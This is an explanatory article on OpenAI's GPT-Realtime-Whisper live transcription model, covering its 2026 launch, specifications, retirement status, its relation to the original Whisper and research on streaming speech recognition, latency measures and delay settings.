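# GPT-Realtime-Whisper: OpenAI's Low-Latency Streaming Transcription Model

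## What GPT-Realtime-Whisper is

GPT-Realtime-Whisper is a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released on 7 May 2026 for developers to build into their own products. It differs from OpenAI's original Whisper model chiefly in its timing, because it transcribes speech while the person is still talking. If a caterer says, "Send the flour to the bakery before noon," the words "Send the flour" can appear on the screen while the caterer is still saying "bakery", and the rest follows a little behind the voice. A model that works only on finished recordings would return nothing until the caterer had stopped talking and the application had sent the whole recording.

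### Batch and streaming transcription

In batch transcription, the model has the complete recording before it produces any text, so it can use later words to interpret earlier ones. For example, "flour" and "flower" sound the same, but the model can choose "flour" if the speaker mentions a bakery later in the sentence.

Streaming transcription works on audio as it arrives, so a model may have to process an ambiguous word before the clarifying context has been spoken. If a caterer says a word that could be "flour" or "flower", the model can output one spelling at once and risk an error, or wait for more audio and deliver the text later. Every streaming system faces this tradeoff, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper lets developers partly control it through a delay setting with five levels, from minimal to xhigh.

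A live transcript therefore has two states. A partial transcript is the text shown while someone is talking, which may still change. A final transcript is the text the service has settled on for a stretch of audio. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription*, a developer guide from the launch period, illustrates both with the greeting "Hello, how are you?" The application first receives "Hello," as a delta and later receives a completion message with the whole greeting. A delta is OpenAI's word for a small piece of new transcript text. A captioning program would display deltas as they arrive, while a program that files medical notes might store only the final text. OpenAI also advises developers to decide how their screens should revise partial text when a later delta corrects it.

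GPT-Realtime-Whisper takes in live audio and returns text continuously. Text that appears piece by piece is not by itself a sign of streaming transcription. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) explains that a service can accept a finished recording and still send back the transcript in pieces. A live connection is not enough either, since a model can receive live audio but transcribe nothing until the application marks the end of a stretch of speech.

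Developers use GPT-Realtime-Whisper through an API (application programming interface), a set of messages by which one company's program can use another's. Most APIs answer each request separately, which suits batch transcription, where a program sends a file and gets a transcript back. OpenAI's Realtime API instead keeps one connection open throughout the conversation. The application sends audio in short chunks, and OpenAI's servers send back events, small structured messages such as the delta. When the application wants a final transcript, it sends a commit, the message that marks the end of a stretch of audio. Developers also use the Realtime API to build assistants that talk back, but a transcription session returns only text.

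### The launch in May 2026

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced three audio models. GPT-Realtime-2 holds spoken conversations, working through requests and using tools such as a calendar. GPT-Realtime-Translate translates live speech in more than 70 languages into speech in 13. The announcement covers GPT-Realtime-Whisper most briefly, in two paragraphs near the end.

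OpenAI promises low latency, meaning a short delay between speech and its transcription. It suggests using the model for captions in meetings, classrooms, broadcasts and events; notes and summaries written during a conversation; voice agents that need a continuous transcript of the user's speech; and faster follow-up work in fields such as customer support, health care, sales and recruiting.

OpenAI's announcement describes GPT-Realtime-Whisper as fast but gives no latency figure, accuracy figure or customer account for it, so anyone choosing a captioning model in May 2026 would have had to measure its speed themselves. The announcement does include measurements for the other two models. OpenAI reported that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 15.2% higher than its predecessor on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning from spoken input. (The gain is in percentage points, from 81.4% to 96.6%, according to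 Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2, Real-Time Translation and Whisper Audio APIs*.) BolnaAI, a company that builds voice AI for India, reported that the translation model's word error rates in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu were 12.5% lower than those of any other model it had tested.

At launch, OpenAI was more reserved about GPT-Realtime-Whisper in its developer guide than in its announcement. It recommended the model for the lowest latency but called it "not a blanket replacement for every transcription model". For higher accuracy, it pointed developers who did not need live text to an earlier model, gpt-4o-transcribe.

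Microsoft also offers the model through Foundry, its cloud catalogue of AI models. Microsoft's *gpt-realtime-whisper* lists version 2026-05-07 as generally available and supported in the Canada Central, France Central and India South regions. According to Microsoft's *GPT Realtime Whisper*, the model can run alongside GPT-Realtime-Translate on the same audio, so that a multilingual event gets a transcript in the speaker's language as well as a translation. OpenAI's announcement does not dwell on this use.

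OpenAI removed the beta version of the Realtime API on 12 May, according to its *Changelog*. Code written for the beta, which old tutorials may use, no longer works, and developers have to move it to the released version.

### Specification

According to OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-Realtime-Whisper*, the model takes audio and produces only text. It does not support function calling, which lets a model trigger actions in other software, so acting on what someone said requires a second model or an ordinary program. The page also lists text as an input, which is a little puzzling. The obvious use would be a prompt telling the model what the recording is about or which names to expect, but according to OpenAI's guide, the released Realtime API does not support prompts for this model.

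Two of the figures are in tokens, the units into which a model divides text or sound. A text token is a short word or part of a longer one. The context window, 16,000 tokens here, is the most material the model can take into account at one time. It limits how much earlier sound and text, such as a surname from some minutes before, can help the model transcribe the next word. The specification gives no rate for converting tokens into seconds of audio, so it is unclear how many minutes the window covers. The rate can't be worked out from bills either, because OpenAI charges for this model by the minute ($0.017), not by the token.

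The second figure is a maximum of 2,000 output tokens. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 1,500 words, or ten minutes of talk at an ordinary pace, which is far too little for an hour-long meeting. The limit presumably applies to each committed stretch of audio and not to a whole session, though OpenAI does not state this explicitly. If so, an application that commits every sentence or two would stay well below it.

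Microsoft lists different figures, with a context window of 128,000 tokens and an output limit of 4,096. The two companies may run the model with different settings, but it seems at least as likely that the 128,000 figure was copied from another catalogue entry, since OpenAI announced the same window for GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI made the model, so its smaller numbers are safer to design for.

The knowledge cutoff is 30 September 2024, about 19 months before the release. In transcription, the cutoff mostly affects spelling. The name of a medicine that came to market in 2025, for example, is probably missing from the training data, so the model has only the sound to work from and may well produce a familiar word that sounds similar. A prompt with the correct spelling would be the natural remedy, but this model does not accept prompts.

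Customers also cannot fine-tune GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which would mean training it further on their own examples. A hospital, for instance, might want to adapt a model to the drug names and accents on its wards. OpenAI has been closing self-serve fine-tuning across its models, and on the day GPT-Realtime-Whisper came out, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. The main things developers can adjust are the delay setting and a hint about which language to expect.

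The page also lists snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model that developers can select to keep its behaviour the same. The only snapshot listed has the same undated name as the model itself, so the name would not show whether the model had changed from one month to the next. OpenAI states the rate limit in minutes of audio per minute. Each live speaker produces one minute of audio per minute, so the lowest paid tier's limit of 100 allows about 100 simultaneous speakers, and the highest tier's limit allows about 1,300. Free accounts have no access.

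OpenAI has not published the model's architecture, its number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), or how many hours of speech it was trained on, in which languages and from what sources. The closest OpenAI comes to describing the design is calling the model "natively streaming" in its guide, without explaining what makes it so. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Realtime-2 and two new voice API models* (2026) described the release as a streaming variant of Whisper. That may be right, but OpenAI has not said whether the two models share a design, training data or anything else besides the name "Whisper". Explanations of how GPT-Realtime-Whisper works inside are inferences from other models whose makers have published the details.

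### Present status and retirement dates

GPT-Realtime-Whisper was OpenAI's first choice for live transcription for just under twelve weeks. On 28 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live-Transcribe for live audio and GPT-Transcribe for completed recordings and committed turns of speech, according to its changelog. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* reports that the live model had lower error rates than GPT-Realtime-Whisper on two multilingual tests. The new live model also fills GPT-Realtime-Whisper's gap in prompt support by accepting a free-form description of the context, a list of keywords and several expected languages at once, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe*.

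The OpenAI migration guide directs developers of live captions to the newer GPT-Live-Transcribe, which works with their existing connection and handling of transcription events. OpenAI's current guide, *Transcription*, also recommends GPT-Live-Transcribe for live audio. It allows existing products to keep using GPT-Realtime-Whisper where it is supported, but does not recommend it for new ones.

Despite that advice, OpenAI has not announced a shutdown of GPT-Realtime-Whisper. OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated (it has announced a retirement, but the model still works) or shut down. As of 18 November 2026, its list of retirements had no entry for GPT-Realtime-Whisper, so the model is active by OpenAI's definition. On 26 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down whisper-1, the API version of the original Whisper, and the gpt-4o-transcribe family on 26 February 2027. On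 present dates, GPT-Realtime-Whisper will outlast the model that OpenAI recommended in May for higher accuracy.

OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. Whisper-1 and the gpt-4o-transcribe models got six months. On the same terms, a notice in December 2026 would keep GPT-Realtime-Whisper in service until June 2027.

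Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for the models it hosts, and these apply to applications that use OpenAI models through Foundry. The June 2026 version of its retirement schedule lists GPT-Realtime-2, with a retirement date of 6 May 2027, but not GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Digital Matters' *Transcription Model Retirement Dates for Captioning* (2026), a guide for organisations that caption their recordings, includes a table based on Microsoft's 21 September update to the schedule. That table does not list GPT-Realtime-Whisper either.

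| Model | Shutdown in OpenAI's API | Retirement in Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | No date as of 18 November 2026 | No date found in the June schedule or the September table |
| Whisper (whisper-1 in OpenAI's API) | 26 February 2027 | 15 December 2026 |
| gpt-4o-transcribe | 26 February 2027 | 15 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, March 2025 version | 20 January 2027 | 15 October 2026 |
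| gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, December 2025 version | 26 February 2027 | 15 June 2027 |
| gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize (labels speakers) | 26 February 2027 | 15 April 2027 |

Microsoft's end dates can change. In June, its schedule listed the December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe as ending on 15 December 2026 and the speaker-labelling model on 15 October. By September, Microsoft had extended both by six months.

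## From the original Whisper to a streaming model

The name GPT-Realtime-Whisper combines two OpenAI product names. GPT-Realtime is its family of voice models for the Realtime API, and Whisper is the speech-to-text model it released in 2022 for anyone to download. The combined name makes it clear that the product transcribes live speech, but does not prove that it shares any parts with the 2022 model, since a company can reuse a well-known name. The 2022 model is well documented, and its design is awkward for live speech. Several research groups have adapted it for streaming, and their work gives a fair idea of how the two models could be related.

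### How the 2022 model works

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave Whisper a standard design because they wanted to study how much a very large collection of imperfect training data could improve speech recognition. A new architecture would have made it harder to tell whether the results came from the data or the design. Whisper is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its encoder turns sound into a numerical description, and its decoder turns that description into text.

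A recording is a list of air-pressure readings. Whisper's software converts it to 16,000 readings a second and then to a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch from moment to moment. The software measures 80 bands of pitch over 25 milliseconds of sound, then moves forward 10 milliseconds and measures again. One second of speech becomes 100 columns of 80 numbers each.

The model takes 30 seconds of sound at a time, or 3,000 columns. The encoder begins with two convolution layers, which combine each column with its neighbours. The second layer moves two steps at a time, which leaves 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. The encoder then applies self-attention, which recalculates the description at each position as a weighted mixture of the descriptions at all 1,500. If a caterer says "Send the flour to the bakery", the description of "flour" can include information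 from "bakery", although that word comes later. The largest version of Whisper repeats this in 32 layers, so by the end each position carries information about the whole window.

The decoder produces text one token at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's description of the window and the tokens it has already produced to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the simplest setting, it then outputs the most probable one. The first few tokens are codes that set the language, the task (transcription, or translation into English) and whether the text will have timestamps. With timestamps on, the decoder puts a start time before each phrase and an end time after it, to the nearest 20 milliseconds. Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio, which helps explain why Whisper's text usually reads smoothly and why it sometimes contains fluent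 sentences that nobody spoke.

For recordings longer than 30 seconds, the software uses the timestamps to place the next window. If a window ends mid-phrase, the decoder gives only the phrase's start time, and the next window begins there so that the model gets the whole phrase. The software can also pass the earlier text to the decoder as context. The method depends on accurate timestamps, and Radford and colleagues warn that a bad transcript of one window can make the next transcript worse.

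OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. About 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired non-English speech with English translations. The "weak supervision" in the Whisper paper's title refers to the transcripts, which nobody had checked by hand for this purpose. Many were the output of older speech recognition programs. OpenAI wrote filters to remove those, using signs such as text entirely in capitals or without a single comma. It also dropped recordings whose language did not match the transcript, unless the transcript was in English, in which case the pair became translation data.

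Radford and colleagues trained the same medium-sized model on smaller samples of the collection to see how much its size mattered. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Increasing the training data from 8% of the collection, about 54,000 hours, to all of it lowered the average error rate from 10.9% to 9.9% in English and from 36.4% to 29.2% in other languages. The larger improvement in other languages is one reason a company might want to build on Whisper when it needs a multilingual model.

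OpenAI released the original Whisper's code and weights (the values of its parameters). The first versions had between 39 million and 1.55 billion parameters.

### Why the design does not stream

The main obstacle to streaming is Whisper's encoder. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue systems, describes the encoder's self-attention as bidirectional, meaning that each position draws on sound from both before and after it. This helps with a finished recording, but in live audio the later sound does not exist yet, and when it arrives it changes the encoder's representation of everything before it. If a speaker says "Send the flour" and then adds "to the bakery", the encoder has to process "Send the flour" again.

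Because the window's length is fixed, this takes a lot of computation. *WhisperKit* (2025), a paper on running Whisper live on a user's own device, describes the simplest way to get new text every second. The software fills the unused part of the 30-second window with zeros, which represent silence, runs the encoder, and repeats this every second as more speech arrives. After the first second of speech, 29 of the 30 seconds in the window are padding. After 30 seconds of speech, the encoder has processed 900 seconds of input.

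It takes less computation to record 30 seconds of audio, transcribe it and start again. *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (Macháček, Dabre and Bojar, 2023) notes that some early live versions of Whisper did this. A word at the beginning of each 30-second window reaches the screen half a minute late, and the cut between two windows can fall in the middle of a word.

The decoder is much less of a problem because it already produces text in order. Once the encoder has processed a window, a program can show the first words while the decoder is still working on the rest. Showing the transcript of a finished recording piece by piece therefore requires only a small change to the original design, but transcribing speech as it happens is harder because of the encoder.

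### Whisper-Streaming: rerunning the model

Macháček and colleagues wrote a program called Whisper-Streaming around the unmodified model. The program keeps recent audio in a buffer. Whenever enough new sound has arrived, say one second, it adds the sound to the buffer and runs Whisper on the whole buffer again. It then compares the new output with the previous one and releases only the opening words that match.

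The researchers took this rule, LocalAgreement, from work on live speech translation, where an earlier comparison had found that agreement between two successive runs worked best. If run *k* returns the word sequence *h*ₖ, the program finds the longest opening stretch that *h*ₖ₋₁ and *h*ₖ have in common and releases whatever part of it is new. Suppose the caterer says, "Send the flour to the bakery before noon," and the program runs Whisper once a second:

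| Run | Audio in the buffer | Whisper's output | Words the program releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | Send the flower | None, as there is no earlier run to compare |
| 2 | 2 seconds | Send the flour to the | Send the |
| 3 | 3 seconds | Send the flour to the bakery before | flour to the |

The reader of the captions never sees "flower", because the second run did not return it again. "Bakery before" has to wait for a fourth run. Agreement between runs tests whether the text has stopped changing, so a wrong word can pass. If the second run had also returned "flower", the program would have released the word and kept it, because it ignores later changes to released text. Macháček and colleagues found that such changes were mostly too slight to affect the meaning.

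To keep the buffer from growing indefinitely, the program cuts it at the end of a sentence once the released text includes the start of the next. It also gives Whisper up to 200 words of earlier text as context to keep names and style consistent. *WhisperPipe* (2026) cuts sooner, at the end of the last released word, which limits how much audio the model reprocesses. It also criticises Whisper-Streaming for requiring two runs to agree whatever the acoustic conditions, when clear speech might need less checking and noisy speech more.

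Macháček and colleagues tested Whisper-Streaming on five hours of English speeches from the European Parliament and on the live interpretation of those speeches into German and Czech. They measured latency from when a speaker said a word to when the program released it. With one-second updates, latency in English averaged 3.6 seconds, and the word error rate was 8.1%, compared with 7.9% when Whisper had the complete recording. In German, latency averaged 4.4 seconds, and the error rate was 9.4%, compared with 9.2%. In Czech, latency averaged 4.8 seconds, and the error rate rose more, from 12.3% to 12.9%. The paper's headline figure of 3.3 seconds matches the English result with half-second updates, which had an error rate of 8.5%.

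Accuracy therefore fell only slightly, but the delay was significant. To find its source, the researchers also ran a simulation in which Whisper's computing took no time. English latency with one-second updates fell to 1.9 seconds, about the length of the two updates that the rule needs. The other 1.7 seconds was computing time, even with an NVIDIA A40, a powerful data-centre chip. Better hardware can reduce the computing time but not the wait for two updates.

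With half-second updates, the English error rate was 9.7% in the simulation, which assumed instant computing, and 8.5% on the real machine. The real machine produced text later but more accurately, probably because more audio accumulated while Whisper was busy, which gave each run more context.

Some delays were also much longer than the overall averages. Whisper-Streaming has no upper limit on latency because it withholds a word for as long as successive runs disagree on it, and across all the settings, the average latency for a single recording reached as high as 16.1 seconds. The parliamentary speeches used for testing were also fairly easy material, since such speeches are usually fluent and have one person talking at a time. The researchers add that the speeches were old enough that they may have been in Whisper's training data, which would make the error rates misleadingly low. But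 when five copies of the program ran in parallel at a multilingual conference to transcribe and translate Czech, English and Ukrainian speech, the researchers judged the quality unexpectedly high.

### Retraining Whisper for live speech

Whisper-Streaming uses much of its computation to reprocess audio it has already transcribed. Other researchers have avoided this by changing the model itself, which they could do because OpenAI had published the weights.

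The central change is a mask, a rule that prevents some positions in the encoder from using information from others. Without a mask, each of the 1,500 positions can use information from all 1,500, for a total of 2.25 million links. A causal mask removes about half of these, the links to later positions. The encoder's output for earlier audio then stays the same when new sound arrives, so the software can store it and process only the new part. The encoder needs further training after this change because it was originally trained with access to the whole window.

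*WhisperKit* applies masks to blocks of sound instead of single positions. If a block lasted one second, it would contain 50 positions. A block-causal mask lets each position use its own block and all earlier ones, while a block-diagonal mask limits it to its own block. Blocks let the encoder use a little of the audio that follows most words, but the software must wait for a block to fill before processing it, so longer blocks delay the text more. *WhisperKit* retrains Whisper Large v3 Turbo, a later and faster version of the model, by self-distillation, in which a modified model learns to match the original's output. The paper compares the resulting encoders on computing time and on error rates for audiobooks and company earnings calls, and concludes that the approach can be scaled up to improve efficiency as well as accuracy in many languages.

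Zhou, Song and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper a second decoder in *Adapting Whisper for Streaming Speech Recognition via Two-Pass Decoding*. The new decoder uses connectionist temporal classification, which assigns a token or a blank to each short slice of sound and then merges the repeats. It doesn't need later sound, so it can supply partial transcripts during speech. Whisper's original decoder then scores the candidate transcripts and picks the best. In the caterer's case, the new decoder might offer both "flower" and "flour", and the original decoder would favour "flour" once it had the rest of the sentence. The new decoder also has a smaller vocabulary of tokens, so it can learn from less data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Whisper can become a capable streaming model with enough retraining data.

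*How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* keeps even less of the original. Its system starts from Whisper's encoder, adds causal masks, and shifts the convolution layers so that they combine each column only with earlier ones. It also replaces Whisper's way of numbering positions, which suits a short fixed window better than a long conversation. With these changes, the system no longer needs a 30-second window. The encoder's output then goes to a large language model, which produces the words in place of Whisper's decoder.

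This work shows a practical way to turn the 2022 model into a streaming one, but OpenAI may not have used it. A company with enough speech data can also train a new model from scratch to transcribe at a set delay, as several have done.

### OpenAI's hosted transcription models

OpenAI's oldest hosted transcription model, whisper-1, runs the open-source Whisper V2, according to a copy of OpenAI's software documentation on Mintlify. V2 is the largest of the 2022 Whisper models, trained for longer. An application sends whisper-1 a finished file and receives the whole transcript at once. OpenAI ignores requests to send the text in pieces. This limitation comes more from the service than from the model, since Whisper's decoder already produces text piece by piece.

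OpenAI's next generation of transcription models did not use the Whisper name. *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (20 March 2025) presented gpt-4o-transcribe and a smaller version, gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, as improvements on the older Whisper models. The new models build on the architectures of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, general-purpose models that handled text as well as sound. OpenAI trained them on large amounts of audio, used its largest audio models to teach the smaller ones, and relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards good output.

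OpenAI has changed its advice on which of the two to use. In January 2026, OpenAI recommended the mini version "for the best results" in its changelog, after an update the month before. By May, it recommended the mini version only where cost mattered more than accuracy.

OpenAI already had a transcription product that accepted live audio before GPT-Realtime-Whisper. In March 2025, Jeff Harris of OpenAI said developers could now "continuously input audio and receive a real-time text stream", according to VentureBeat. The new development in May 2026 was a transcription model that OpenAI had designed for live sessions.

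In October 2025 OpenAI followed with gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize, which adds diarisation, or working out who spoke when. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize*, explains that developers can supply two- to ten-second recordings of up to four known speakers, whose speech the model then labels by name. Microsoft's Moneypenny (2025) promoted the model's "ultra-low latency" in *Real-Time Speech Intelligence for Global Scale*. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize*, OpenAI's own API offers it only through the service for recorded audio, so "real-time" in the name of a transcription product can mean only that it processes recordings quickly.

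The models differ in when they return text. If a caterer talks for one minute, an application using whisper-1 waits for the minute to end, sends the file and receives all the text together. With gpt-4o-transcribe, the application can also send the file after the minute is over, but it receives the first words while the model is still transcribing the rest. Streaming output from a finished file in this way shortens the wait after the speech, but it doesn't help a deaf guest who needs captions during it. GPT-Transcribe, from July 2026, can work in the same way or join a live session, where the application sends sound throughout the minute but the model starts transcribing only when the application commits a turn. If the caterer pauses four times and the application commits at each pause, the text arrives in four batches. GPT-Realtime-Whisper and its successor, GPT-Live-Transcribe, return text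 while the caterer is talking, so the captions can keep up.

| Model | Takes live audio | Streams its output | Timestamps | Speaker labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper-1 | Not natively | No | Words and segments, plus subtitle files | No |
| gpt-4o-transcribe and mini | Yes, though OpenAI recommends them for files | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize | No | Yes, but labels come only with finished segments | Start and end of each segment | Yes |
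| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | Yes | Yes, during speech | None documented | No |
| GPT-Transcribe | Yes, one committed turn at a time | Yes, from a file or after a commit | No | No |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | Yes | Yes, during speech | No word timestamps | No |

OpenAI's models can't label speakers in live transcription sessions, according to *Speech to text*, the company's guide to transcribing files. Even with a finished file, the speaker-labelling model sends the first pieces of text without a name and adds one only when it completes a segment, probably because a few words aren't enough to identify a voice reliably. A newsroom that wants both live captions and a transcript with names would have to run one model during the interview and another on the recording afterwards.

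The newer models also lack some earlier features. GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe provide neither word timestamps nor speaker labels, and OpenAI confirms that GPT-Live-Transcribe returns no confidence scores. When OpenAI released the two models, it told developers who needed subtitle files to stay with whisper-1, but whisper-1 and the speaker-labelling model are both due to shut down in February 2027. Unless OpenAI adds these features to a current model before then, customers who depend on them will have to switch to another provider or run open models themselves.

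### What the name shows

In a launch guide table that contains its only direct comparison of the two Whispers, OpenAI describes whisper-1 as "not natively streaming in the same way". This wording makes it unlikely that GPT-Realtime-Whisper is just the old model inside a program like Whisper-Streaming. But "natively" has no fixed technical meaning, so it could equally describe a Whisper encoder retrained with a causal mask or a model that took nothing from Whisper.

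The delay setting doesn't settle the question either, because Whisper-Streaming can also trade time for accuracy by changing the length of its updates, and a masked encoder could do so by changing the length of its blocks.

The specification gives better clues. GPT-Realtime-Whisper's knowledge cutoff falls nearly two years after the Whisper paper, so it can't be using the 2022 weights unchanged. Its output limit of 2,000 tokens would also be strange for a model of the original design, which processes at most 30 seconds of audio at once. Ordinary speech of that length is about 75 words, or 100 tokens. The speaker-labelling model from the GPT-4o family, however, has the same output limit and context window, so GPT-Realtime-Whisper may be closer to that family than to the original Whisper. This evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI could apply standard limits to unrelated models, and the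 two models' cutoff dates differ by four months.

OpenAI uses the name "Whisper" loosely. Its July 2026 migration guide is addressed to "existing Whisper users" and includes customers of both whisper-1 and GPT-Realtime-Whisper. OpenAI then dropped "Whisper" from the name of GPT-Live-Transcribe, which has the same five delay settings as its predecessor. The name seems to be a brand for speech-to-text rather than a label for a particular design. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-Realtime-Whisper shares weights or a design with the original Whisper, so The Next Web's "streaming variant of Whisper" remains a reasonable guess.

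OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-Realtime-Whisper, so outsiders cannot easily find out how it works. Researchers could examine the original model's encoder, apply a mask to it and measure what changed, but they can only send audio to the new model and study the text it returns. The 2022 model is also free to use under the permissive, open-source MIT licence, and anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it after OpenAI closes whisper-1. Customers can use GPT-Realtime-Whisper only as long as OpenAI or Microsoft chooses to host it.

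## Delay: waiting longer for a more accurate transcript

The word that settles an ambiguity often comes straight after it, so even a short wait can make a live transcript more accurate. For example, "ice cream" and "I scream" can sound the same at the start of a sentence. If the next word is "melts", the speaker said "ice cream", and if it is "whenever", the speaker said "I scream". Another half-second of audio would probably include enough of the next word for a model to choose correctly.

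In *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling*, Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical example in which only waiting improves accuracy. The input is a series of coin tosses, and the correct output at each step is 1 if the current toss differs from the next one and 0 if they match. Any program that has to answer before the next toss will be right half the time. With a delay of one step, it can be right every time, and a longer delay doesn't help.

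The next word or two will settle many ambiguities in speech, but Zeghidour and colleagues point out that an unclear name may make sense only later in the discussion. Catching every such case would require waiting for the whole recording, which is batch transcription. For live speech, the useful question is how much each additional fraction of a second improves accuracy.

### Three kinds of latency

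"Latency" can refer to several intervals. Word latency is the time from the end of a spoken word to the appearance of its text, which caption readers experience as the gap between the voice and the screen. Time to first partial is the time from when the person stops talking to the next piece of provisional text. Time to final is the time from when the person stops talking to the final transcript, and it matters most to a program that acts only on final text.

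The timeline below shows all three for the sentence "Send the flour to the bakery before noon." The numbers are invented.

| Time (invented) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The caterer starts speaking |
| 1.0 s | The caterer finishes the word "flour" |
| 1.8 s | "flour" appears on the screen |
| 3.0 s | The caterer finishes the word "before" |
| 3.4 s | The caterer finishes the word "noon" and stops speaking |
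| 3.8 s | "before" appears on the screen |
| 3.9 s | Voice activity detection reports the end of speech, and the application commits the audio |
| 4.2 s | "noon" appears on the screen |
| 4.5 s | The final transcript arrives |

Word latency is 0.8 seconds for "flour", "before" and "noon". Time to first partial is 0.4 seconds, from 3.4 to 3.8, and that partial still lacks the last word. Time to final is 1.1 seconds.

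Published figures often start or stop timing at different points. In its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, starts timing once voice activity detection has reported the end of speech and the test program has asked for a final transcript. By that definition, timing starts at 3.9 seconds in the timeline, so the first partial takes 0.3 seconds and the final 0.6. Excluding the half-second before the commit is fair for measuring the transcription model, which did not cause it, but the caterer still waits through it.

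*FastEmit* (2020), a paper on making models output text sooner, defines "partial recognition latency" as the time from the end of speech to the last piece of text in the final result. In the timeline, that is 0.8 seconds, when "noon" appears, so it differs from time to first partial despite the similar name.

A provisional word can also change after it appears. *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2020) measures latency up to the moment when a word's text is on the screen and will never change again. If the screen showed "flower" at 1.8 seconds and "flour" at 2.3, the latency by that stricter rule would be 1.3 seconds. The paper divides latency into computation latency, which faster hardware can shorten, and confidence latency, which depends mainly on the model. A delay setting lets users choose how much confidence latency to accept.

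### The five delay settings

The delay option controls how long GPT-Realtime-Whisper waits before it outputs text, according to *Realtime*, OpenAI's reference for its live audio interface. OpenAI's launch guide suggests a use for each level. The examples in the last column are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

| Setting | Use that OpenAI suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| minimal | Interactions in which latency matters most | A game that responds to spoken commands |
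| low | Live captions with low latency | Captions at a lecture |
| medium | A balance of latency and accuracy | Notes that a support agent glances at during a call |
| high | Work in which accuracy matters more than immediate display | A sales call that a manager reads straight afterwards |
| xhigh | Work that can tolerate the most delay in return for more context | A running record of a hearing |

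OpenAI does not give a delay in milliseconds for any level, because the exact delay can vary with the model's configuration. The names only rank the levels, so a developer can expect high to wait longer than medium, but can't tell from the documentation whether the difference is a tenth of a second or a whole second, or whether the five levels are evenly spaced. OpenAI is also cautious about the benefit, saying that a higher setting "can improve word error rate".

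OpenAI tells developers to choose latency and accuracy targets before adjusting the delay setting, and then to test on audio like their own, not on synthetic speech alone. The recordings should include the microphones, phone lines, accents, background noise and specialist words that the product will encounter, as well as long sessions and speakers who switch languages. OpenAI also advises counting empty, truncated and late transcripts separately from word error rate, because a few calls that failed completely may barely change an average over all words.

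A developer could play the same recordings through the model at all five delay levels and choose the lowest one that meets the accuracy target. It makes sense to set the language hint first. According to OpenAI's reference, the hint improves both accuracy and latency, so it may make a higher delay unnecessary.

The setting may affect partial transcripts much more than final ones. In *Realtime API Transcription Feedback*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that higher delay levels made partials start later in the successor model, GPT-Live-Transcribe, but the final transcript took about the same time on average at every level. These were first experiments with short phrases on the day of that model's release, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, the choice of level matters much more for captions than for a program that reads only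 final transcripts.

### How published models delay their text

OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-Realtime-Whisper implements a delay level. Kyutai, a French research laboratory, and Mistral, a French AI company, have published the methods their own models use. Those models show one way to build an adjustable delay and what it can achieve, but GPT-Realtime-Whisper may work differently and have different error rates.

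*Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents Mistral's model of the same name. Its encoder is causal, meaning each position uses only current and earlier sound. Other researchers have retrained Whisper's encoder to work this way, but Mistral trained a new one from scratch. Each position can draw directly on at most the previous 15 seconds of sound, which keeps memory use from growing during a long session. The encoder produces a description every 20 milliseconds, and a small adapter merges every four into one, so the rest of the model works in steps of 80 milliseconds.

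A causal encoder alone would leave the "ice cream" problem unsolved, because it has no access to later sound. The solution is to output the text late. Kyutai calls its technique delayed streams modelling. It places the audio and the transcript on the same time grid, like two rows of a spreadsheet, and then shifts the transcript row to the right. Without a shift, the model would estimate the probability of the text at step *t* from the sound up to the same step:

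P(*y*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* stands for sound and *y* for text. With a shift of *k* steps, the model can also use the next *k* steps of sound:

P(*y*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₊ₖ, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The model produces the text for step *t* only after the audio for step *t* + *k* has arrived.

At every step, Voxtral Realtime's decoder outputs either a piece of text or a padding token, which means "wait". Most steps have no text, so they get padding. For example, suppose the delay is 480 milliseconds, or six steps, and "flour" ends one second into the recording. One second is 12.5 steps, which rounds up to 13, and adding six gives step 19, at 1.52 seconds. The decoder outputs padding until then, while the encoder processes the next words, "to the". The decoder then outputs a marker for the start of a word, and "flour" follows at about 1.6 seconds, or a little later if the word takes several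 tokens.

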